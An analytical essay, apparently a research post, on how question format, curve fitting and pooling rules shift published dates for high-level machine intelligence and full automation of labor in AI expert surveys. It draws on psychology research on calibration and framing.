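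The narrow tasks show a similar pattern. On at least 26 of the 32 tasks, the probability group's median was still below 90% in the year when the years group's median reached 90%. It was above 90% on only two, transcription and translating a newly discovered language with the help of a single bilingual document. The listed years are not enough to determine the other four. Where the groups agreed at 50%, their forecasts often diverged later. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, both groups were at 50% in year 10, but the years group reached 90% by year 15 and the probability group was still at 60% in year 20. On the Lego and song tasks, the probability group's forecast was higher than the years group's in year 10 and lower in year 20.

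The 2016 survey reveals little about the early part of the curves. On 28 of the 32 tasks, the years group's median date for a 10% chance came before year 10, the first year on the probability group's list. The 2019 list started earlier, and its answers suggest flattening:

- Five tasks had a median date of exactly year 5 for a 10% chance. The probability group's chance for year 5 was higher than 10% on four of them, including 50% for the essay and 40% for Python code.
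- Nine tasks had a median date of year 5 or year 10 for a 50% chance, and the probability group was higher on six.
- Six tasks had a median date of year 10 for a 90% chance. The probability group was higher on two, level on one and lower on three.

The probability group's lead shrinks as the probability rises and has disappeared by 90%, as we would expect if its curves were flatter.

The results differ for more distant milestones. For HLMI in 2016, the years group gave a 10% chance at 15 years, while the probability group gave 1% within 10 years and 10% within 20. By year 40, the probability group was 20 percentage points lower. If the two curves cross, they must do so very early, when both are close to zero. For surgeons, FAOL and the occupations respondents expected to be automated last, the probability group was already lower when the years group reached 10%.

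For near-term tasks, the format therefore mostly affects how soon people become confident, while for HLMI one format puts the whole visible part of the curve later than the other does. If both groups expect a task within a decade or so, its published 50% date may hardly depend on the format, even when its 90% date does. For HLMI, changing the format also moves the 50% date.

### What random assignment can and cannot establish

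Because the format was assigned at random, pessimists could not choose to give probabilities rather than years. Especially in the large 2023 sample, the difference between the results must come from the two versions of the question or from how the organizers processed the answers.

It is less clear which difference between the two versions is responsible. They differ in what they ask people to write and in which points on the probability curve they mention. The HLMI question asked the probability group about 10, 20 and 40 years and mentioned no later date. The years group had to say when the chance would reach 90%, and its median answer in 2016 was 100 years. To separate the effect of the format from that of the listed years, a survey would also have to vary those years at random within the probability group, which none of the four did. The nearest substitute is the comparison between 2016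 and 2019, but the definition, the sample and the state of AI changed along with the list.

Different people answered in each format, so the surveys can't show how the effect varies from person to person. Nearly everyone might give somewhat later dates if asked for probabilities, or many people might answer consistently while others give very different curves. Only a survey that asked the same people in both formats could distinguish these cases, but someone who noticed a conflict might adjust the second answer to fit the first.

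Some errors are also possible in only one format. In 2023, the organizers removed 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell over time. Some respondents apparently thought they had to divide 100% among the listed years. Someone who did this might write 20%, 30% and 50% for years 10, 20 and 40, meaning that HLMI was certain to arrive by year 40. The surveyors would read the same answer as only a 50% chance that HLMI arrives by then.

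The organizers removed answers that added up to 100% only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, which removed another 117 answers from 67 people. Anyone who misunderstood the question but never gave falling probabilities stayed in the data, and their answers would make the probability group's forecasts look later than intended. Grace and colleagues don't report how common this was.

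In 2023, respondents most often skipped the fixed-probabilities question about automating AI researchers, which nearly 10% of those who saw it left blank. If they skipped it because they thought the date was too remote to name, the remaining answers would look too early. Some people did write "never", which the organizers converted to 100 million years, a figure that hardly moves a median.

These exclusions are probably too few to explain the main result. The two kinds of exclusion for misunderstood probabilities removed 672 of the 17,793 sets of answers about milestones, just under 4%. Even if all of them came from the probability group, they would be around 8% of its answers. The final HLMI groups had 875 and 837 people, a difference that an even random split could easily produce. Uneven exclusions on that scale could shift a median a little, but not from 20 years to 40.

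Random assignment also does not show which group was more accurate, because researchers are comparing the two groups' answers with each other and not with what happened.

### Tasks and occupations

The surveys contain a second inconsistency, larger than the format effect and easy to confuse with it. Respondents put FAOL, which is about every occupation, decades later than HLMI, which is about every task. But if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

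The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both formats. In 2016, the group asked for years gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 90 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. The group asked for probabilities gave a median chance within 20 years of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. The group asked for years also expected HLMI ten years before the automation of AI researchers, although HLMI would have to be able to do AI research.

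Later surveys found the same result. The pooled 50% date was 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 gap of about 70 years is roughly four times the 17-year gap between the two question formats for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but mention two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People also reached the FAOL question after forecasting the automation of several specific occupations, including one they had picked because it seemed especially hard to automate. Thinking about a hard case first may well make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have thought that tasks and occupations were not so closely connected, in which case part of the gap would reflect a real difference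 in what they were forecasting.

The effects of the answer format and of asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL) can add up. In 2016, researchers who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 40 years, while those who were asked for the probability of FAOL within 50 years said 3%.

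## Experiments on other quantities and on judgments of time

Psychologists compared the two formats long before anyone tried them on AI researchers. Most of their questions were about quantities the experimenters could look up, such as the populations of countries, so the answers show which format is more accurate as well as whether the formats differ. These experiments usually found that people are overconfident when they supply the values. Overconfidence can't fully explain the AI survey results, because people who supply years give earlier dates for HLMI, not just a narrower range of dates. The most similar experiment on judgments of time found a format effect in the opposite direction.

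### Supplying values or supplying probabilities

For quantities other than time, the equivalent of the fixed-years format is to name some values and ask how likely the true value is to lie above or below each. In the fixed-probabilities format, people answer with amounts instead of years.

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared the two ways of asking in the 1970s, using 20 quantities and five groups of seven to nine students. Two groups got fixed probabilities. For each quantity, they gave the values they thought the truth had a 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% chance of falling below. One group saw these chances as probabilities and the other as odds. The other three groups got fixed values, in questions such as how likely it was that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. They answered with probabilities, odds, or odds on a logarithmic scale.

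If a person is well calibrated, half of the true values should fall between her 25% and 75% values, and only 2% should fall below her 1% value or above her 99% value.

| What the students supplied | True values inside the middle 50% range | True values outside the 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| Values, for fixed probabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Values, for fixed odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities, for fixed values | 57% | 5% |
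| Odds, for fixed values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale, for fixed values | 31% | 20% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 2% |

The students who named values for fixed probabilities did worst at the extremes, where a third of the true values fell outside ranges that should have excluded only one in fifty. Those who gave ordinary probabilities or odds for fixed values did much better. But the students who used the logarithmic scale also had fixed values, and a fifth of the true values fell outside their ranges, so fixing the values doesn't guarantee good answers.

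Some of the advantage of fixed values may come from hints in the questions. The experimenters chose the values, presumably knowing the right answers, so a student who thinks Canada has 100 million people can learn something from a question about 25 million. No surveyor could put such a hint into a question about HLMI, because nobody knows the date.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports a later experiment that used choices instead of direct questions. Participants compared an uncertain quantity either with a wheel showing a fixed probability or with fixed values of the quantity. The fixed-value method did slightly but consistently better. Participants using it contradicted themselves less often, gave more accurate and more precise estimates, and finished slightly faster. Most participants preferred it.

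Other comparisons favor fixed values less consistently. Pitz gave 44 students both formats and found worse calibration with fixed probabilities. But among weather forecasters predicting the next day's high temperature, Murphy and Winkler found that the five who supplied temperatures for fixed probabilities were better calibrated than the four who supplied probabilities for fixed ranges. In one of the two experiments, 27% of the true temperatures fell outside ranges that should have missed 25%. There were only nine forecasters, but they had made such forecasts every day and seen the results, and that experience may matter more than the format.

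Asking for the probabilities of fixed values can also produce very inaccurate answers. Staël von Holstein asked 28 people for the probabilities of fixed ranges of temperature and rainfall. A quarter of the true values fell in the lowest part of the participants' distributions, to which they had given a probability of only 7%, and another quarter fell in the highest part, to which they had given 21%.

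Budescu and Du found no difference in calibration between the formats when the same people used both. They showed 63 accounting students a year of prices for 40 unnamed stocks and asked about each stock's price three months later. The students gave the probability that the price would be above $20, as well as ranges they were 50%, 70% and 90% sure would contain the price. The 50% ranges were too wide, the 70% ranges about right and the 90% ranges too narrow.

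Giving several ranges together probably helped. When Teigen and Jørgensen asked each person for a single range, the required confidence made little difference to its width. An AI researcher in the fixed-probabilities format gives dates for 10%, 50% and 90% together, so she can at least see that the dates should differ.

### Making an interval or judging one

Experimenters can avoid giving hints by taking the fixed values from other participants. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003), Hansson, Juslin and Winman had 20 students make intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries. Each student made 120 intervals, 40 each at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Another 20 students then judged how likely each of these intervals was to contain the true population, without being told its assigned confidence level.

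Overconfidence here is the average stated confidence minus the share of intervals that contain the truth. It was about 10 percentage points among the judges and significantly higher among the makers (p = 0.004), although both groups assessed the same intervals.

The judges then made their own intervals for the same countries, and were about as overconfident as the original makers, even after expressing doubts about 120 intervals made by someone else. So the judges were not simply more careful people.

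*Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged intervals they were given instead of producing their own. According to Haran's dissertation on reducing such overconfidence, intervals that people are 90% sure of typically contain the right answer about half of the time.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and asked for the probability of each. In three experiments, they found that this significantly reduced overconfidence, which they attribute to making people consider every possible outcome. The fixed-years format also divides the future into periods, but respondents give the cumulative probability by each year and don't give one for the time after the last year.

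Telling people to make wider ranges helps less. Alpert and Raiffa, whose unpublished 1969 draft inspired much of this research, gave students detailed feedback and urged them to spread out their extreme values. In two of their groups, the share of true values outside the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%, still more than ten times the correct 2%. Hession and McCarthy asked students to check that their middle ranges held half of the probability, and most of those who changed their ranges made them narrower.

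An analyst could instead widen everyone's ranges by some factor after collecting the answers. But in a reply reproduced in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron writes that no mathematical fix will work consistently, although some psychological ones might help a lot.

### Why the intervals are too narrow

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference between making and judging intervals with the naive sampling model. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) develops the same model for intuitive confidence intervals in general. According to the model, someone who has to estimate the population of Burma proceeds in three steps:

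1. She recalls a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia.
2. She recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries.
3. She treats these few countries as representative of all Asian countries and reads her answer directly from them.

When asked for a probability, she gives the share of the recalled countries that meet the condition. If one of four has between 25 and 60 million people, she puts the chance that Burma does at 25%. When asked for an interval, she gives the range that covers the required share of the recalled populations.

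Her only mistake is to forget how small her sample is; she doesn't deliberately ignore any evidence, and nothing in this process favors large or small countries. The mistake makes her intervals too narrow, but it does little harm to her probabilities, because shares in small samples err about equally in both directions and the errors largely cancel out over many questions.

Suppose someone recalls the populations of three Asian countries and gives the range from the smallest to the largest as an interval that should be 100% certain to contain Burma's population. If Burma is a typical Asian country, it is equally likely to be the smallest, second, third or largest of the four, so it falls outside the range half of the time. With n recalled countries, the range contains the answer with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is only 75% for seven countries. Hansson and colleagues also got 50% for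 three countries in a simulation using the populations of 188 real countries.

Narrower ranges have the same problem. With four recalled values, an interval that should contain the truth 50% of the time contains it about 34% of the time. A small sample is usually less spread out than the population it comes from, which reduces the figure to 39%. The rest of the drop occurs because the middle of the sample usually differs from the middle of the population.

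The model also predicts that people with more examples to draw on will make better intervals. Pitz's results fit this. He asked for ranges that should have contained a third of the true values. They contained 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, the topic he presumed his participants knew most about. In a production-scheduling game run by Pickhardt and Wallace, 32% of outcomes fell outside the players' 98% ranges for forecasts three days ahead, compared with 7% for forecasts one day ahead. HLMI has few close precedents and many forecasters put it decades away, so intervals for its date are probably much too narrow.

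The model doesn't fit the experiment on countries perfectly. It predicts almost no overconfidence among the judges, but they were overconfident by about 10 points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the makers and judges recalled some of the same countries. A judge who recalled exactly the same countries as the maker would find the same share of them inside the interval and be just as overconfident.

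The model can also be applied to dates. Suppose that forecasters estimate when a new technology will arrive by recalling how long three earlier ones took, and that these times are drawn from an exponential distribution with a median of 40 years.

| Years until the probability reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curve that the recalled cases come from | 6 | 40 | 133 |
| Median answer in the fixed-probabilities format | 20 | 40 | 82 |

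In the fixed-years format, the forecasters' answers for years 10, 20 and 40 would average 16%, 29% and 50%, which are the correct points on the curve. People who supply years would therefore give a later 10% date and an earlier 90% date than people who supply probabilities, but both groups would give the same 50% date.

### Living to an age and dying by it

Of the well-studied questions, those about life expectancy are the most similar to questions about AI timelines, since both ask when something will happen. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues found that the answers depend on whether the question mentions living or dying. Some respondents gave the chance that they would live to at least a certain age, and others gave the chance that they would die by that age. The two chances should add up to 100%. But in three studies with 2,300 respondents, the life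 expectancies implied by the answers were 7.4 to 9.2 years longer when people gave their chances of living. Teppa, Thorp and Bateman later found the same effect in the Netherlands and Australia, with a sample of 2,000 people in each country.

Those questions all named the ages. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, added a version that asked for the age itself. They randomly assigned UK residents to one of four questions and analyzed 417 responses. Two of the questions asked participants to complete the sentence "I expect to live to age ____" or "I expect to die by age ____". The other two asked for their chances of living to, or dying by, 65, 75, 85 and 95. They then fitted a curve to each person's chances and took the age by which the person had a 50% chance of dying.

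The "die by" wording shortened estimated life expectancy by six or seven years with fixed ages but lengthened it by three years with the direct question. The reversal appeared again in a representative sample, where the average answer to the direct question was 83.5 for "die by" and 81.7 for "live to". Comerford and Robinson did not expect the reversal and say they cannot explain it.

Asking whether HLMI will exist by a certain year resembles the "die by" wording, because both ask for the probability that an event will have happened by a given time. With the "die by" wording, people who were given fixed ages put their deaths nine years earlier than people who named an age, whereas in the AI surveys, people who are given fixed years put HLMI later.

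The results also imply that average answers in the two formats differed by only about a year when the question said "live to", so changing a few words removed nearly all of a nine-year difference between the formats. However, Wu, Stevens and Thorp also used "live to" wording and found "very low consistency" between answers in the two formats.

The comparison with AI has limits. The direct question asks for one best guess and, unlike the fixed-probabilities format, doesn't mention a probability. People also know far more about human lifespans than about the time it takes to build HLMI. The fitted curves also included a 100% chance of being alive now and a 0% chance of being alive at 130, two points that no participant supplied. Still, the experiment shows that asking for probabilities doesn't always make an event seem further away.

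Comerford and Robinson proposed three reasons why giving probabilities might make people more sensitive to wording. One was that giving probabilities is tiring, but the researchers found no good evidence for this. People who had to give probabilities were no more likely to abandon the survey, and their slightly higher rate of asking for help could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that people misreport probabilities was better. Of the 220 people asked for probabilities, 28 gave answers implying that they were more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one, and 24 of these had the "die by" wording. Some may have read "die at 75 years old or younger" as asking about dying at around 75, which would allow the answers to fall with age. The fixed-years format in the AI surveys also asks for the chance that something has happened by each date, and a similar misreading could explain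 some of the falling probabilities that the organizers removed.

Rounding also depended on the wording. Of the 21 people who treated reaching 65 as certain, 18 gave a 100% chance of living to that age and only three gave a 0% chance of dying by it. Many people use round numbers as rough verbal labels. In the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, 23% of respondents put their chance of living to 75 at 50%. When interviewers followed up, only 37% of this group said that living to 75 and dying before then were equally likely.

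The third proposed reason is that a question directs attention to the outcome it names. "How likely are you to live to 85?" brings to mind reasons for a long life, such as healthy parents, while "How likely are you to die by 85?" brings to mind illnesses. Comerford and Robinson didn't test this, but they cite one of the studies by Payne and colleagues as support.

### Which causes fit the AI surveys

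In the AI surveys, people who answer with probabilities almost always give later dates for HLMI and other distant milestones than people who answer with years. For nearer tasks, their curves are flatter, and in the 2019 survey they were often more optimistic at five and ten years. None of the surveys directly tested what causes these patterns, so we can only work out what each possible cause would produce and compare that with the results.

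If people who supply years give ranges that are too narrow, their 10% dates should be too late and their 90% dates too early. This fits the steeper curves they give for many near-term tasks, but not their answers about HLMI. In 2016, people who supplied years gave an earlier 10% date for HLMI than people who supplied probabilities, though narrow ranges should have made it later. Narrow ranges also have no clear effect on the 50% date, so they don't clearly explain the large difference between the two groups there.

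Narrow intervals could still be part of the explanation. If another effect makes people who supply years give earlier dates overall, narrow intervals would reduce the difference at 10% and increase it at 90%. But that other effect would have to account for the difference in the 50% dates, which is the one that matters for headlines.

People may start by giving each period the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This is called partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Three listed years create four periods, including the time after the last year. An even spread gives probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% by those years, whether they are 1, 5 and 10 or 10, 20 and 40. The more people rely on this starting point, the closer their answers will be to those figures.

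The table below compares the even spread with the median answers from the surveys. The column for the years group shows the probabilities implied by the dates that group gave.

| Milestone and survey | Year | Years group | Even spread | Probability group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay, 2016 | 10 | Over 50% | 25% | 25% |
| History essay, 2019 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Simple Python code, 2019 | 10 | 50% | 75% | 70% |
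| HLMI, 2016 | 40 | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| HLMI, 2023 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 30% |

For the essay and the Python code, the probability group's answers are close to the even spread, and much closer to it than to the years group's answers. A tendency toward the even spread would also explain why the probability for year 10 rose so much between 2016 and 2019, when the list of years changed. These are some of the clearest cases, though. The essay's 85% for year 10 in 2019 is above the 75% an even spread would give, so something else must have raised it.

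For HLMI, the answers don't fit an even spread at all. An even spread would have raised the 2016 answer for year 40 from 50% towards 75%, but the median answer was 30%. It would have left the 2023 answer for year 20 at 50%, but that was also 30%. People who think HLMI is far away apparently don't feel obliged to give each period an equal share.

Some laboratory evidence also points against a large effect. Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that their method kept its advantage when they changed the width of the range and the number of intervals, though the answers may still have changed.

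An anchor is a number that people start from and then stay too close to. The listed years could act as anchors by suggesting when the event is likely to happen. People might take a list that ends at year 40 to mean that HLMI will arrive within 40 years, but this would make the probability group's dates earlier, not later.

People might instead anchor on their own first answer. ESPAI's HLMI questions list the years and the probabilities in rising order. Someone asked for probabilities who first gives a 1% chance by year 10 may not raise it enough for years 20 and 40, so her later answers imply dates that are too late. Someone asked for years who first answers 15 years for a 10% chance may not add enough time for 50% and 90%, so those dates are too early. The two groups would then nearly agree on their first answers and differ more on later ones.

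This fits the 2016 results quite well. The first answers about HLMI, 10% at 15 years and 1% at 10 years, could come from the same curve, but by year 40 the groups were 20 percentage points apart. The answers about truck driving follow the same pattern, as the groups agreed at year 10 but differed by year 20.

The 2019 survey is a problem for this explanation. Its list for narrow tasks started with year 1, when the chances should have been low, so anchoring on the first answer should have lowered the probabilities for years 5 and 10. The actual probabilities were often higher than the years group's dates implied. Perhaps an even spread matters more for tasks that seem close, but this is a guess made after seeing the data.

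Selvidge found in the laboratory that question order matters, at least in the fixed-probabilities format. When students gave their 25%, 50% and 75% values before their 1% and 99% values, 8% of the true values fell outside the 98% range. When they gave the extremes first, 16% did. Reversing the order of the HLMI questions for half of the respondents would be an easy way to check whether order affects AI forecasts. If anchoring on the first answer causes the format effect, starting with 90% and year 40 should greatly change the effect and might reverse it.

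The life-expectancy studies suggest that naming an outcome makes it seem more likely. The fixed-years question asks how likely it is that HLMI will exist by a given year, so it should bring to mind reasons to expect HLMI and lead to early dates, but in the surveys it led to late ones.

The other format might have a stronger effect in the same direction. "How many years until" assumes that HLMI will arrive and leaves only the timing open, whereas "how likely is it" also allows for obstacles. If people who answer with probabilities think more about what could go wrong, their curve would be lower at every year, as it is for HLMI. I prefer this explanation for distant milestones, but mostly because the others fit them worse. It predicts a smaller effect for near-term tasks that hardly anyone doubts, and does little to explain why their curves should be flatter.

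The AI surveys discussed here have not included an equivalent of the "live to" question, which would be how likely it is that HLMI will *not* yet exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. If attention matters here as it does for life expectancy, this wording should give even later dates than the current one. A large change would show that researchers' probabilities depend on which outcome they are asked about, but would not by itself prove that attention explains the difference between the formats.

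People may also use the probability scale in a distorted way. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (2025) discusses a model in which people represent a probability p by its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), limit it to a range and then combine it with an anchor. If the anchor is 50% and gets half the weight, a belief of 10% comes out as 25% and a belief of 90% as 75%, which would flatten the probability group's curve.

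But a distortion doesn't create a format effect by itself. Let r be the rule that turns a forecaster's real belief into the number she writes. If her beliefs follow the curve F(t), she writes r(F(t)) in the fixed-years format. In the fixed-probabilities format, when asked for her 50% year, she gives the year for which she would write "50%", where r(F(t)) = 50%. Both formats then give the same distorted curve. They give different curves only if people distort the probabilities they write differently from the ones they read.

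Even then, the HLMI answers are hard to match. With equal weights, the anchor would have to be about 16% to turn a belief of 50% into an answer of 30%. This anchor would raise any belief below 16%, but the median answer for year 10 in 2016 was 1%. To answer 1%, a respondent would have to believe the chance was about 0.06%, or one in 1,800. A few respondents may have believed that, but it is implausible that the typical researcher did, given that the other group in the same field gave HLMI a 10% chance within 15 years.

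## How one survey yields several headline dates

ESPAI's organizers combine answers from both question formats into a single date for HLMI. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, 24 years away. Other calculations from the same answers give 17, 20, 34, 40 or 1,310 years.

### From three answers to a published date

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), "aggregate forecast" means a curve that combines answers from both formats. The organizers build it in four steps:

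1. They clean the answers. For example, if someone asked for a number of years writes "2033", they subtract 2023 and record 10. They remove incomplete and contradictory answers, and replace "never" with 100,000,000 years.
2. They turn each person's answers into three points on a graph of probability against time. "A 50% chance within 20 years" and "20 years until a 50% chance" become the same point.
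3. They fit a gamma curve to each person's three points.
4. At each year, they take the mean of everyone's fitted probabilities. The published date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

The organizers have used essentially this procedure since the 2016 survey. AI Impacts describes the 2022 result as an "equal mixture" because every person's curve has the same weight. In 2023 the two formats had almost the same number of respondents, so they had nearly equal weight.

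Mixing the formats makes the third step necessary. The two formats have no question in common, so their answers can't be averaged together until each person has a whole curve. Adamczewski points out that comparing surveys also requires curves, because "within 10 years" meant by 2032 in one survey and by 2033 in the next.

### Three points and two parameters

A gamma distribution has a shape k and a scale θ, and its density at time t is proportional to

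t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Changing the scale stretches the curve along the time axis and multiplies all its dates by the same number, so only the shape affects the ratios between dates. Choosing the shape to match the respondent's ratio between the 10% and 50% dates therefore also fixes the ratio between the 50% and 90% dates, whatever the respondent said about 90%.

Suppose Hana gives 10 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Because her 50% date is twice her 10% date, a gamma curve fits both answers only if its shape parameter is about 4.5. That curve reaches 90% at 1.76 times its 50% date, or about 35 years. If Hana gives 100 years for a 90% chance, no gamma curve passes through all three points.

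The organizers choose the curve with the smallest total squared error in probability:

[F(10) − 10%]² + [F(20) − 50%]² + [F(100) − 90%]²

For Hana, the best-fitting gamma curve passes almost exactly through her first two answers. It gives more than 99.999% by year 100, where she said 90%, but this error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the total squared error. Any gamma curve that rises slowly enough to fit her third answer adds more than that at years 10 and 20. Her third answer therefore has almost no influence, and she would have received the same curve if she had said 1,000 years instead of 100.

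Many respondents' answers are easier to fit with a curve than Hana's. For example, in 2023 the median answers for HLMI from the group asked for years were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a curve fitted to those three answers misses the first date by only about half a year.

### The choice of curve barely matters

Adamczewski found real cases like Hana's. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. He judged that minimizing squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. In the worst fits, the curve matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point.

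He recommends measuring the error with the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

−[p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

If p is 90%, this grows without limit as q approaches 100%, so a curve can no longer fit the third answer badly and still have a small error. He also tried other families of curves, including the Weibull, the generalized gamma and interpolated curves of his own design that match all three answers exactly.

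None of this changed the pooled curve much. Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why, since some of the errors looked systematic, but he notes that most of the fits were acceptable. The size of the errors may also help explain it. If 15% of respondents had curves 10 percentage points too high in a given year, the mean for that year would be only 1.5 points too high. The fits were also most reliable around each person's 50% point, the part of the curve that matters most for a 50% date.

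His public code repository, *espai* by tadamcz, has settings for five families of curves, three measures of error and five pooling rules. The interpolated curves need no measure of error, so there are 55 combinations for each format, though not all of them give usable results. An analyst who wanted a different headline date could move it much further by changing the format or the pooling rule than by changing the curves, which have little effect.

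### The 50% times for HLMI

The table shows how many years after the 2023 survey the chance of HLMI reaches 50%. The figures for probability averaging come from Grace and colleagues, and the others come from the raw answers that Adamczewski reports.

| Answers used | Probability averaging | Median | Mean of the years given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 17 | 20 | 1,310 |
| Fixed years | 34 | 40 | Not available |
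| Both formats | 24 (published) | | |

The last column has a gap because people in the fixed-years format never named a year for 50%. Estimating that year for some of them would require extending their curves well beyond year 40.

In the fixed-years format, the mean probability of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years, so fitting gamma curves barely changes the 34-year estimate. We can't check the 17-year estimate as simply, because nobody in the fixed-probabilities group gave a probability for a named year.

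The published 24 is slightly below 25.5, the midpoint of 17 and 34, because the organizers average probabilities rather than dates. On the same straight line, the fixed-years group's mean is about 39% in year 24. The two groups together average 50%, so the other group's mean must be about 61%.

The 2022 survey shows the same pattern. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a pooled 50% time of 29 years for people asked for years, 46 years for people asked for probabilities, and 37 years for everyone together. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, both groups' times fell by 12 years, so the gap between them stayed at 17 years, while the combined time fell by about 13.

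### Why a mean of years can reach 1,310

Of the people asked for years, 85% said HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years. The 875 answers averaged 1,310 years, so they add up to about 1.15 million years. The answers of 50 years or less contribute at most about 37,000 years, so about 97% of the total comes from the other 15% of people. A single answer of one million years could account for most of the total.

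The mean for a 90% chance is about 457,000 years, almost entirely because four of the 875 respondents wrote "never" and the organizers recorded each "never" as 100 million years. If they had used a billion years instead, the mean would have been about 4.6 million years. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the longest time any other respondent gave, which would make the mean depend on one person's answer.

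Averaging probabilities avoids most of this problem, because answers of a million years and a hundred million years both mean a probability of about zero for 2047. Grace and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the number they used for "never". Medians hardly depend on it either, as long as fewer than half of the respondents say "never".

A gamma curve always rises to 100%, which implies that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, though perhaps after an extremely long time. It therefore can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a real chance that HLMI will never exist. This has little effect on a 50% date a few decades away, but more on the upper end of the pooled curve.

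An earlier survey shows a milder version of the same problem with means. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported answers that 170 people gave in 2012 and 2013. Some had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence, some belonged to the Greek AI association, and others were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The survey used only the fixed-probabilities format and defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

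| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | People who ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

The median and mean dates for a 50% chance are 41 years apart, although both come from the same answers in the same format. Müller and Bostrom explain that an answer can't be earlier than the survey but can be thousands of years too late. One person choosing the year 5000 would move the mean 50% date by about 18 years.

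The means would have been much later still if Müller and Bostrom had included the "never" answers. Counting the seven "never" answers for 50% probability as the year 5000 would move the mean from 2081 to about 2201. Counting them as 100,000,000 years, as ESPAI's organizers later did, would put it more than four million years away. The mean of 2081 therefore depends on the latest year on the survey's menu and on the decision to leave out the "never" answers.

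Leaving out "never" answers can also make a median earlier. At 90% probability, 28 of the 170 people ticked "never". If their answers were counted as later than everyone else's, the median would be roughly the 60th percentile of the years the others gave, which must be 2075 or later.

The choice between median and mean even changes which group appears to expect HLMI sooner. The median 50% date was 2040 for those who had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2050 for the most-cited authors. The mean dates were 2073 and 2072, which puts the most-cited authors a year earlier.

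### Medians start later and finish earlier

Adamczewski wanted to compare four pooling rules: the mean and median of probabilities, and the mean and median of years. The mean of years was useless for the reasons above, and the two medians agree, so he compared only the mean and median of probabilities. For HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations he examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. Median pooling therefore gives later dates than mean pooling for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

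The answers about FAOL show why. In the fixed-years format, the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12%, but the median was 2%. Most people considered it very unlikely, while a minority gave much higher probabilities and pulled up the mean. By 2500, most of the fitted curves are close to 100%, and a minority of doubters pulls the mean below the median.

For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with fitted probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. A median is awkward here because it can move quickly from near zero to near 100% as the balance between the groups shifts. A mean of about 50% would describe the division better, though hardly any respondent would hold that view. The answers about HLMI have no such split.

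He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the rule multiplies n people's odds together and takes the nth root. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the result is equivalent to a probability of 3.2%, while the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the geometric result drops to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean drops only to about 5.1%.

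This rule fails on the survey data because many people gave exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero can drag the pooled result to zero. Adamczewski made the rule work by replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones, but the result then depended heavily on the chosen limits. With limits of about 10% and 90%, it roughly matched the ordinary mean. He considers those limits too strict, since the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates. The comparison roughly shows how little the published curve responds to differences between very small probabilities, such as 1% and 0.1%.

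### Adamczewski's later date

Adamczewski's own headline forecast uses median pooling, his interpolated curves and both question formats. It also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving the two questions equal weight.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

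(The FAOL row comes from his code. Grace and colleagues report 2116 for the 50% date.)

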